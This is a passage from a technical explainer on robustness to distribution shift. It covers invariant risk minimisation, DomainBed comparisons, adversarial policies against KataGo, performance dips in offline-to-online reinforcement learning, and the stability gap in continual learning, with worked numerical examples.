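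On Waterbirds, the model with the best worst-group accuracy had an average accuracy about four points lower than a model given long ordinary training. The method also needs a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the model later classifies. It prepares a model only for changes in the proportions of the same groups, not for images outside them, such as birds photographed in a living room.

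### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires less knowledge about the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) assume that the data come from several known environments, such as different countries, and that a shortcut's reliability varies between them. Suppose grass indicates a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, so no single level of confidence in the grass is right for both. If a cow's shape is equally reliable in both, a rule based on shape avoids this problem. IRM therefore looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best choice in every environment.

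It is hard to enforce this exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss:

sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss as all outputs are scaled up or down)²]

A nonzero slope means that more confident or less confident answers would suit the environment better. The number λ sets how much the slope counts.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that read every digit perfectly would match the label 75% of the time. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

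| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM gave up accuracy on the familiar data and came close to the network that couldn't see colour.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how much IRM's success depends on the number of training environments. They studied data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, with d dimensions in total, have a relation that varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right rule when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, it relies partly on the varying features, and a classifier that uses only those features can even achieve a lower training loss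 than the right rule. Images may have hundreds of varying features, and few developers have data from hundreds of environments, such as different hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that their own theorem was pessimistic about how many environments IRM needs, and two or three were enough in their experiments.

The second counterexample concerns non-linear data. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that behaves almost exactly like the right rule on inputs from the training environments, and like an ordinarily trained classifier on inputs far from them. It scores very close to the best possible on IRM's objective, which depends only on the training environments. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label, the classifier's accuracy falls to nearly zero. The proof shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training would find it, so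 this is another case of underspecification. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also describes a simple setting in which IRM selects a rule that generalises worse than another invariant one.

### Ordinary training with fair tuning

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for training on several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and performing well on a new one. They had tested these methods on different networks and datasets, and had often chosen the settings in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions in a test suite called DomainBed. They held out one domain at a time from seven image datasets, tried 20 random choices of settings for every method, and repeated the whole procedure three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

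| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group-robust training | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Best of the nine | 67.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ordinary training had looked weaker in earlier work because those studies used smaller networks, less careful tuning, and less data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images).

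The right-hand column is unrealistic because its settings were chosen using labelled images from the domain that is supposed to be new, but it helps explain IRM's results on the coloured digits. With those settings, IRM averaged 70.2% on the new domain, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. Both averaged about 52% when the settings were chosen using data from the training domains. To benefit from IRM, a developer needs a way to choose a good λ, and using data from the training domains did not work here.

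DomainBed was also a hard test for group-robust training, because the groups were the training domains and the test domain wasn't one of them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one on Waterbirds, where training and testing used the same groups.

In newer comparisons, ordinary training has mostly stayed close to the best methods. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training beat all the recent special methods on DomainBed once it was better tuned, with no other changes. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), two newer methods, Fishr and SAGM, scored 85.5% and 86.4% on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ordinary training scored 83.8% and IRM 81.1%. But ordinary training had already scored 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, so SAGM's lead of 2.6 points is not much larger than the 1.9-point difference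 between the two scores for ordinary training.

The advantage of a specialized training method can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a method that beat the alternatives by two to four points on three datasets when only the last part of the network was trained. When the whole network was trained, the new method scored 95.0% on one of the PACS tests, compared with 95.2% for IRM and 95.1% for ordinary training.

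Larger networks and better augmentation did raise the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way, and the variety of CLIP's training images accounted for most of its robustness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that someone who needs to classify cartoons would normally do best to collect and label a few cartoons.

### Changing a finished network

A few labelled examples may be enough to make a network more robust if it has already learned the right features but relies on them too little. The developer can then freeze every layer except the last and retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the groups are equally common, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues for this method. It takes much less compute than retraining the whole network, and only the small dataset needs group labels.

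Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to shortcuts. The last layer can only recombine the features it receives, some of which may already mix the animal with its background. This may also be why fine-tuning the last layer helped so little in Barbu and colleagues' tests on household objects.

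Adaptation at test time needs no new labels. One common approach is to make small changes to the network that increase its confidence in its answers on the new inputs. This helps if most of the answers are already right, because it moves uncertain cases towards the correct class. But if a network classified cows on sand as camels with 70% confidence, adaptation would strengthen the mistake. Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift also needs no new labels, and it is safer when its assumptions hold.

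Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered adapting models to test data promising because nobody can check in advance which features will stay reliable. So far, the advantage of adaptation over good training seems modest. *ERM++* matched UniDG, an adaptation method, without updating the model on test data.

### When imbalance can help

Chou and Hoang (2026) found in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, sometimes did better without group-balanced training data, even though such data removes the reward for using a shortcut. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to decide whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on lists for which it was always wrong. They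 trained 30 networks of each kind and counted those that reached 100% on this test at some point.

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

(Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine.)

The likely explanation is what Chou and Hoang call shortcut saturation. With the usual loss for classifiers, the correction from each example is proportional to the probability that the network assigned to the wrong answer. A network that follows the shortcut with 90% confidence receives a correction of 0.1 from an ordinary example and 0.9 from an exception. As it becomes more confident, the ordinary examples contribute even less. In the two-layer networks, the exceptions eventually had about 17 times as strong an effect as the ordinary examples.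 These networks apparently had enough capacity to learn the full rule while still using the shortcut, whereas nearly all the one-layer networks continued to rely on the shortcut alone.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that saturation can also stop a network from learning the right rule, but the exceptions are vanishingly rare in their proof, whereas here they made up 10% of the data. The failures on balanced data were also different. The shortcut was useless there and the two-layer networks did not come to depend on it, but they didn't learn the full rule within the training time.

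This evidence doesn't yet justify unbalancing real datasets. In an easier version of the task, the networks with two layers and two heads learned the rule from balanced data every time. In a harder version, a one-layer network did better than any with two layers. Chou and Hoang didn't test group-robust training or reweighting, so their experiment doesn't show that imbalance works better than those methods.

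### Robustness and causal models

All these methods need information that an ordinary training set lacks. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) helps explain why. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict the effects of an intervention, such as giving patients a drug, and not merely which things tend to occur together. The paper proves that any agent able to make good decisions after a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment.

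The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified example, an agent has to guess whether a lamp is on and gets one point if it is right. We want to know p, the probability that the lamp is on when the switch is up.

1. Tell the agent that someone will force the lamp off with probability r, and otherwise put the switch up and leave the lamp alone.
2. The lamp is then on with probability (1 − r) × p. The best guess is "on" if this is more than ½ and "off" if it is less.
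3. Raise r until the agent changes its guess. If that happens at r = 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

Asking similar questions with the switch down gives the other probability. If the two probabilities differ, the switch affects the lamp. An agent that always picks the better option must therefore contain enough information to work out both probabilities, even if nobody trained it to describe lamps.

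The full theorem covers every variable that affects the agent's reward. If the agent always comes within δ of the best possible average reward, the errors in the extracted model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these shifts.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of them. Robustness to a few changes, such as new backgrounds, implies only partial causal knowledge.
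- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on which its reward depends. This fits a classifier but not a robot. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that does so.
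- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem can fail for a few finely tuned environments.

The theorem doesn't show that training for reward will produce a causal model, or that today's networks contain one. The causal model also doesn't have to be a recognisable part of the network, since the information may be spread across the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't support IRM in particular.

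It does rule out robustness to all these shifts without the corresponding causal knowledge. Even unlimited data from one source may not supply that knowledge. Records of symptoms and diagnoses can show exactly how often the two occur together, but the same frequencies could arise whether the disease causes the symptoms or the symptoms cause the disease. If a hospital sees more patients with coughs, the right response depends on which is true. Group labels, multiple environments and experiments can each supply part of the missing information.

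### Training on known failures

Another remedy is to find cases where a system fails and add them to its training data. Go is a favourable place to try this, because the rules never change and a program can play as many practice games as its developers can afford. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a team led by Tony Wang trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged, although it was not good at Go in the usual sense. Human experts could learn to beat KataGo the same way.

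Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-built positions resembling the known attack, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on it. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular versions of the problem but not the general principle, much as Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an update that addressed one cause.

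An attacker searches for mistakes, so its win rate against a defended program greatly overstates how often the program would fail in ordinary games. KataGo, for example, remained superhuman against opponents who played normally. Training on known failures is still worthwhile when the same failure is likely to recur by chance, as it was with the coin in CoinRun. After such training, developers still need to search for new failures, because a model that handles the old ones may still fail on close variants.

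## Why does a trained system often get worse when it starts learning online?

Developers can't prepare a system for every situation in advance, so some let it keep learning from its own experience while it is in use. This online learning should help the system adapt to a shift, but performance often falls below its starting level soon after online learning begins, then recovers. This temporary fall is called a performance dip.

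Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward. Researchers usually train the agent offline first, on a fixed set of recorded experience, because an untrained agent's mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. They then let it act and fine-tune its policy on the results. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of an agent that controls a hospital's heating and cooling. The agent can learn from records of the existing controls how to keep the rooms comfortable. It has to try new settings to save energy, but patients and staff must stay comfortable while it learns.

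Wang and colleagues measure the depth of a dip as

(worst later return − starting return) / starting return

The return is the total reward from one episode, or one full run of the task. If an agent's return starts at 90 and falls to 27 before reaching 95, its degradation is (27 − 90) / 90, or −70%. The measure does not reflect how long the dip lasts, and a single unlucky episode can determine it. Even an agent that had stopped learning would usually score below zero, because its returns vary from episode to episode.

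### How one wrong estimate misleads an agent

To choose between actions, many agents use value estimates, which are learned guesses of the future reward that follows from each action. They usually improve these by bootstrapping, which means correcting one estimate with the help of another. After each action, the agent calculates

target = reward received + discount × estimated value of the next state

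new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

The discount, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from every step without waiting for the end of the episode, but it spreads any error in one estimate to others.

Wang and colleagues describe a simple case in which this goes wrong, illustrated here with invented numbers. An agent can choose action A, which is worth 0.8, or action B, which it estimates at 0.5. B brings no immediate reward and leads to a state that never occurred in the recorded data, so offline training never corrected the agent's estimate of 1.5 for that state. Choosing B actually earns only 0.2 in total. The step size is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

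The agent correctly chooses A until it tries B once to explore. The target is 1.5, so the estimate for B rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.0, which is now higher than the estimate for A.

| Episode | Action | Return | New estimate for B | New estimate for the unseen state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exploring | A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | B, to explore | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.925 | 0.525 |
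| 3 | B | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.363 |
| 4 | A | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.363 |

The agent earns 0.2 for three episodes before it returns to A, and its degradation is −75%. Exploring caused the first of these episodes, and the wrong estimate caused the other two. If the agent had correctly valued the unseen state at 0.2, trying B would have lowered its estimate of B to 0.35, and it would have returned to A immediately.

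A smaller step size doesn't remove the problem. With a step size of 0.1, the agent would have to try B five times before B looked better than A, but it would then choose B for six more episodes before going back to A.

In a realistic task, an agent can choose from many unfamiliar actions, and offline training has corrected none of its estimates of their value. The errors don't cancel out because the agent picks the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates.

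Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in agents controlling simulated robots. They fine-tuned the agents for 10,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method, then checked which actions the new policies preferred in 1,000 states from the recorded data. The policies had shifted towards actions with high original estimates that offline training had avoided, probably because the data contained nothing like them. Agents fine-tuned with a more cautious method mostly did not show this shift. This supports the explanation, although other changes in the network could have contributed to the dip.

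### Fast learning with a dip, or slow learning without one

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues started with nearly optimal policies and fine-tuned them with SAC and three methods that should offer some protection against a drop in performance. The first keeps a fixed copy of the old policy and chooses between its actions and those of a new one. The second penalises large changes to the policy. The third trains ten value networks and combines their estimates cautiously. With each method, performance fell severely in at least one of the two tasks.

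To test whether better policies lose more performance, they also trained agents on recorded data of three quality levels and fine-tuned them with SAC. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the better agents clearly lost more. In two other tasks, all the agents dropped to nearly the level of random actions, so the better ones lost more only because they had started higher. For example, a drop to a score of 10 is a loss of 89% from 90 but 75% from 40. The offline training was still useful, since the fine-tuned agents eventually outperformed agents that had learned online from scratch.

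The cautious methods designed for offline training can also keep learning online. One, InAC, learns only from actions like those in its data, so it doesn't bootstrap from arbitrary estimates. InAC and two similar methods mostly prevented the dip, but they improved slowly, and in some tasks SAC ended far ahead of them.

Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same trade-off with a method that penalises an agent for departing from the recorded actions. If they kept the penalty at its offline strength, learning was very slow. Removing it worked well for a simulated hopping robot whose training data came from random actions, but made performance collapse immediately when the data came from a competent policy. Their solution was to adjust the strength of the penalty during fine-tuning:

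change in strength = K₁ × (average return − target return) + K₂ × max(0, average return − latest return)

The average is over recent episodes. While the agent is below its target, the first term loosens the penalty so that the agent can improve. If the latest return falls below the recent average, the second term tightens the penalty. The developer has to choose K₁, K₂ and a sensible target. The second term can respond only after performance has begun to fall.

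### Letting the new policy take over gradually

Another approach is to let an agent explore only where a mistake can do little damage. An unusual action at the start of an episode can take a robot into unfamiliar states for the rest of it, whereas one near the end has little time to cause harm. An earlier method called Jump-Start uses two policies. At first, a guide policy learned offline controls most of the episode, and a new policy controls only the last few steps. As the new policy performs better, it takes over earlier in the episode.

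It is hard to decide when to hand more steps to the new policy. Jump-Start compares recent returns with the best so far, allowing for some tolerance. Wang and colleagues found that nearly optimal starting policies needed a small tolerance and weaker ones needed a larger one. A developer would have to find the right tolerance by trial and error in the real environment, which in their example is a hospital treating patients. Wang and colleagues also tried several fixed schedules that expanded the new policy's control at different rates, and all led to severe dips in performance.

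Their remedy, Automatic Jump-Start, works as follows:

1. It trains a guide policy offline with InAC and makes a copy, the exploration policy, which it will update with SAC.
2. It trains a separate network on the recorded data to estimate the return of the guide policy.
3. During fine-tuning, it uses the new experience to keep estimating the return of the two policies combined. This estimate is more stable than an average of a few recent returns.
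4. After each episode, if the estimate for the combination is at least as high as the original estimate for the guide, the exploration policy takes over a few more steps.

With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, every successful check shifts control of four steps from the guide policy to the exploration policy. The guide policy also keeps learning cautiously, so the agent can improve even while the exploration policy controls very few steps.

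Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with three qualities of data for each, and ran every combination 15 times without tuning any settings. On average, Automatic Jump-Start had only a slightly deeper dip than InAC, and its final improvement was similar to SAC's. When the starting policy for HalfCheetah was nearly optimal, the exploration policy never controlled more than about 100 of the 1,000 steps. It took over much more quickly when the starting policy was weaker.

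The handover still depends on a learned estimate, which could be wrong in a new environment. If the estimate were too high, the exploration policy would take over too soon. The experiments were a mild test of this risk, because the robots were simulated and their online task was the same as the one in the recorded data.

### When the estimates are too low

To avoid overestimates, many offline methods deliberately give low values to actions missing from the data. This can cause underestimates instead. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, describe a "downward spiral" in which an agent's pessimistic estimates lower its estimates for good actions.

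Suppose again that action A is worth 0.8, and that a second action, C, is worth 0.5. The agent estimates both correctly. When it starts acting, A takes it to a state slightly different from any in the data, and the agent's pessimistic estimate for that state is 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate for A falls to 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.8), or 0.45, so the agent now prefers C.

An underestimate can last longer than an overestimate because the agent avoids the action and gets no new evidence about it. When the agent overestimates an action, it keeps choosing it and soon corrects the estimate. In this example, the agent has to explore A twice more before the estimate rises above 0.5. If the agent keeps using a pessimistic training method online, the method also keeps lowering the estimates for actions the agent hasn't tried.

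Zhou and colleagues observed the spiral in agents fine-tuned without access to their original data. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in a kitchen. The success rate of two common offline methods fell to almost zero and never recovered. A third method, designed to keep value estimates realistic, recovered but hardly improved on its starting performance. All three worked as intended when the original data made up part of every training batch.

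The researchers varied the share of old data in each batch between 0% and 25%. The agents' estimates fitted the new experience well in every case, but the less old data they trained on, the less accurate their estimates for the old situations became. Keeping the old data prevents this, but on three tasks, agents that kept training on it with a pessimistic method learned more slowly than agents that started from scratch with the same data and an ordinary online method.

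Pessimism from combining several networks can also go too far. Wang and colleagues trained agents with ten value networks and used the lowest of the ten estimates as the value of the next state. In two of three tasks, performance fell quickly and did not return to its starting level within 700,000 steps. Agents with two networks also had a severe dip, but they recovered and learned a better policy. Using the median of the ten estimates sped up learning but did not make the dip shallower.

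The right amount of pessimism may depend on whether the environment has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic policies, which aimed for the highest predicted reward, with pessimistic policies trained on the same data, which stayed where the predictions were most certain. After fine-tuning on the original task, the pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and the optimistic ones averaged 57.2. When the researchers increased gravity and friction, added noise and changed the rewards, the optimistic policies averaged 68.2 and the pessimistic ones 33.8. The comparison covers only two simulated robots with two datasets each, but the ranking reversed in all four cases.

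### Unlearning, forgetting and a warm-up

Zhou and colleagues call a drop in an agent's return at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the agent may still recover. They use "forgetting" only when the agent has lost so much of what it learned offline that further online training can hardly restore it. In the kitchen task, the agents trained with all three methods unlearned, but only the two whose returns stayed near zero also forgot.

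Their remedy is a warm-up in which the agent acts in the real environment with its old policy for the first 5,000 steps and stores the results without learning from them. It then discards the original data and trains on the stored steps and new experience, using an ordinary online method without pessimism. The stored steps contain states similar to those in the original data, for which the agent's estimates are less pessimistic, and this keeps the spiral from starting.

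Storing the results of random actions during the warm-up helped very little, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more data before learning starts. A warm-up of 1,000 steps sometimes made learning unstable, and one of 20,000 steps could slow it down.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. After offline training, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of online learning, it succeeded in all 20. If the two policies had been equally good, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. A competing method that learned online from scratch, with the same recorded data, had no successes after 50 minutes. These scores don't measure how the arm performed while it was learning, and in simulation, performance still dipped with the warm-up method.

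The researchers examined that dip by testing agents every 2,000 steps in six simulated environments. Performance fell after the warm-up but recovered much faster than with two pessimistic methods. In the states the agent met online, its policy had changed little from the original, so it kept what it needed for the task. The policy had changed more in situations from the old data, some of which no longer mattered. For example, one set of recordings covered nearly a whole maze, while the online task was to reach a single place in it.

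In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, freezing the policy while the value estimates kept updating only delayed the dip. They froze it for 10,000 or 30,000 steps, and performance fell as soon as the policy could change again. They suggest that the policy still had to adapt to both the new estimates and the new states, and that this temporarily made it worse.

They also argue that without the original data, no method can avoid a dip in every environment. In the worst possible environment, a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure, so a policy can't safely change at all without knowing which changes are harmful. InAC and Automatic Jump-Start both kept the recorded data and had only small dips, which suggests that a severe fall is often avoidable in practice.

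### Keeping the policy or keeping the data

Zhou and colleagues got their best results by discarding the original data, but this works badly in other tasks. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which approach would work by comparing the trained policy's return with the average return in its training data. If the policy is better, fine-tuning should preserve it, for example with a warm-up. If the data are better, the agent should keep training on them. If the two are about equal, the choice should make little difference.

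They tested this in 63 settings, which combined 21 task-dataset pairs with three offline training methods. In each setting, they compared the best method of preserving the policy with the best method of reusing the data.

| What worked better online | Policy better than data | About equal | Policy worse than data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | **24** | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | **2** | 3 |
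| Reusing the data | 2 | 4 | **19** |

The bold figures are the 45 correct predictions, or 71%. Only three predictions were the opposite of what happened. Someone who always recommended preserving the policy would have been right in 27 settings. The rule was poor at identifying ties, getting only two of eight right, though the differences in most of these were small.

A policy can perform worse than the data it learned from when the recordings come from near-experts and the only reward is for completing the task. In 13 of 23 such settings, resetting the network to random weights and training it on both old and new data gave better results than keeping the trained weights, even though performance fell sharply at first. When the policy was better than the data, a warm-up beat continued pessimistic training in 27 of 32 settings. Pessimistic training won only when the policy was already close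 to optimal.

Li and colleagues also examined the value estimates of agents fine-tuned without the old data, in one example where the policy was worse than the data and one where it was better. In the first, the estimates' error on the old data rose above 1,000 within 100,000 steps and the values diverged. In the second, the error peaked at about 100 and the values did not diverge. A version of the rule that used value estimates instead of actual returns to choose between the two approaches was right in only 51% of the settings and predicted the opposite of the result in 30%.

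To separate a dip from later progress, Li and colleagues split an agent's best performance into three parts:

best return = offline baseline + stability + plasticity

The baseline is the return of the policy or the data, whichever is higher. Stability is the worst return minus the baseline, so it is never positive. Plasticity is the best return minus the worst. The three add up to the best return. An agent that starts at a baseline of 60, falls to 20 and then reaches 90 has 60 − 40 + 70 = 90, and one that rises steadily from 60 to 90 has 60 + 0 + 30 = 90. The equation is true by definition and doesn't explain either result, but it shows why rapid improvement can be misleading. The first agent gained 70 points after its dip, and 40 of those only recovered what it had lost.

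### How long recovery takes

How far performance drops matters less if it recovers quickly. In November 2026, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reported recovery times for an agent that keeps several policies and picks one at each step. Across 24 runs, three in each of eight settings, the median time to return to the starting level was 12,000 steps. Each run had 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 recovered within 38,000.

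Half of the runs used the original task and half used a version with different physics and rewards, but recovery times were similar. The median for each setting was between 17,000 and 26,000 steps for the hopping robot and between 7,000 and 11,000 for HalfCheetah, whether or not the task had changed. With only three runs per setting, small differences could easily be missed, but the result suggests that much of the delay came from the switch to online learning and not from the changes to the environment.

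How long a given number of steps takes depends on how often the system acts. A robot arm that acts ten times a second gets through 12,000 steps in 20 minutes, while a heating system that changes its settings every five minutes would need six weeks. These recovery times also come from only one method and two simulated robots. A run counted as recovered the first time it returned to its starting level, even if it later fell again.

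The paper recommends keeping the old policy as a fallback or delaying large updates. A fallback limits the damage if someone notices soon enough that performance has dropped. Delay alone may not help much, judging by the agents that Zhou and colleagues froze for up to 30,000 steps.

### The stability gap

Image classifiers also get temporarily worse when they learn something new, and they don't estimate future reward, so wrong value estimates can't be the only cause. A network that trains only on a new task tends to overwrite the weights that old tasks depend on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data. With enough replay, a network can end training with good accuracy on both old and new tasks.

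De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found that such networks can still lose old skills for a while. Researchers had usually tested a network only after it finished each task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every update and saw accuracy on old tasks fall sharply just after a new task began, then recover at least partially. They called this the stability gap.

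In one experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object in tasks of five kinds each. At the end, its average accuracy over all the tasks was 32.9%. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged only 0.5%, so at some point it had lost almost all its ability on a typical old task. Testing only once every 1,000 updates would have missed part of this drop and given an average low of 3.6%.

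The gap grows when the new task is less like the old one. In another experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits at three angles in turn. The lowest accuracy on the old tasks averaged 94.3% when the angles were 10 degrees apart and 69.2% when they were 80 degrees apart, a difference of 25.1 points. Average accuracy at the end of training differed by only 6.6 points.

### Why replay reacts too late

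With replay, each update follows the slope of a loss that combines the new task and the old ones. When a new task begins, the network has already learned the old ones, so the slope of their loss is close to zero. The first updates therefore reduce only the new task's loss. They damage the old skills, which makes the slope of the old tasks' loss steeper, and replay starts to repair the damage only then. De Lange and colleagues concluded that replay preserves old skills partly by relearning them.

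A network with just two weights, u and v, is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the old task requires the weights to be equal and the new task requires u to be 1. The combined loss is

½(u − v)² + ½(u − 1)²

Both weights start at 0, which is perfect for the old task, and u = v = 1 would be perfect for both tasks. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent goes as follows:

| Update | u | v | Error on the old task (u − v) |
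|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

The first update moves only u, because the old task's loss has no slope at the start. This creates an error on the old task, which shrinks towards zero as v catches up. Better replay would not help, because the old task counts fully in the loss from the beginning. If both weights had moved together in a straight line from 0 to 1, the old task would have had no error at any point.

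Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) confirmed in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that the gap doesn't depend on having too few stored examples. They gave an image classifier all the data from every earlier task, and its accuracy on the first task still fell sharply each time a new task began. They argued that researchers should therefore change how they optimize a network as well as the objective they optimize it for.

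Their first attempt at this had no clear, consistent benefit. They used a method that removes any part of an update that conflicts with the old tasks. In the two-weight example, this method would not catch the harmful first update, because the old task's slope is zero and there is no conflict to detect.

Other remedies make the change less abrupt. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces the gap by starting the weight of new examples at zero and raising it gradually. In the two-weight example, giving the new task a tenth of its normal weight cuts the largest error on the old task from 0.5 to 0.05 but makes learning take more than eight times as long.

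Momentum, which carries each update partly in the direction of earlier ones, can make the gap worse. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found that momentum makes many training methods overshoot when the task changes. Clearing it at that point often helped, and a modified training method helped more, though less than earlier work had predicted.

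### The same gap in agents

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) demonstrated the gap in agents that learned to balance a pole. The three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each presented the agent's four sensor readings in a different mathematical form, along with a label identifying the task. After a new task began, the agents kept practising every old one, with equal amounts of experience from each task.

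Pusch and colleagues ran four learning algorithms 50 times each and tested the agents every 15 steps during the first part of each task. With all four algorithms, performance on an old task fell sharply after at least one switch between tasks, then recovered partly or completely. In the main experiment, the researchers cleared the stored experience and the training method's momentum at each switch. The fall also occurred when they kept both, so clearing them did not cause it.

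They then tested policies along the straight line between the weights before and after each new task, to see whether it was a safer path than the one training took. For two algorithms, SAC and a version of it for tasks with a fixed set of actions, performance on the first task stayed close to normal along the whole line. A path of good policies therefore existed, but training passed through worse ones. For the other two, DQN and DDPG, performance also fell sharply along the line.

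Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with agents that moved from offline to online learning. They blended a nearly optimal starting policy with the final policy that SAC had learned. A blend of 70% old and 30% new performed nearly as badly as random actions, and performance recovered only when the new policy made up about 80% of the blend. A straight path between the old and new policies is therefore not always safe. An agent also can't follow one while it is learning, because it doesn't know the final weights until it has finished.

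### Lost skills that come back easily

The stability gap also occurs in language models when developers keep training them on new text, as *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes. Much of what seems lost may still be in the network. Studies reviewed in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that language models could regain abilities that seemed lost after a different prompt or a few old training examples, far less than they would need to learn those abilities from scratch.

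The paper's own experiments suggest that forgetting involves two processes. When a model learns new facts, it quickly loses access to all the old ones at once, because its answers shift towards whatever the new facts have in common. It also forgets each old fact separately, but more slowly. The first process could explain why performance falls suddenly and returns easily, much like the unlearning that Zhou and colleagues found in agents. The evidence comes from one small model, deliberately made an extreme case, and one pretrained model, and the researchers expect some of the recovery to be weaker with real data.

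## How does sparse feedback prolong the dip, and when is the dip acceptable?

A system that learns online recovers from a performance dip by finding out which of its actions went badly. Sparse feedback, which arrives rarely, late, or only as success or failure, slows this down, so the dip can last much longer even if it gets no deeper. For example, a heating controller may get feedback only when a tenant complains, and a robot may get a reward only for finishing a whole job.

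### The same mistake with fewer reports

The agent in the earlier example could choose action A, worth 0.8, or action B, which earned only 0.2 but led to an overvalued state. With feedback after every episode, it chose B three times before returning to A. In a second case, it learns B's outcome only one time in ten, on the 1st, 11th and 21st times it chooses B.

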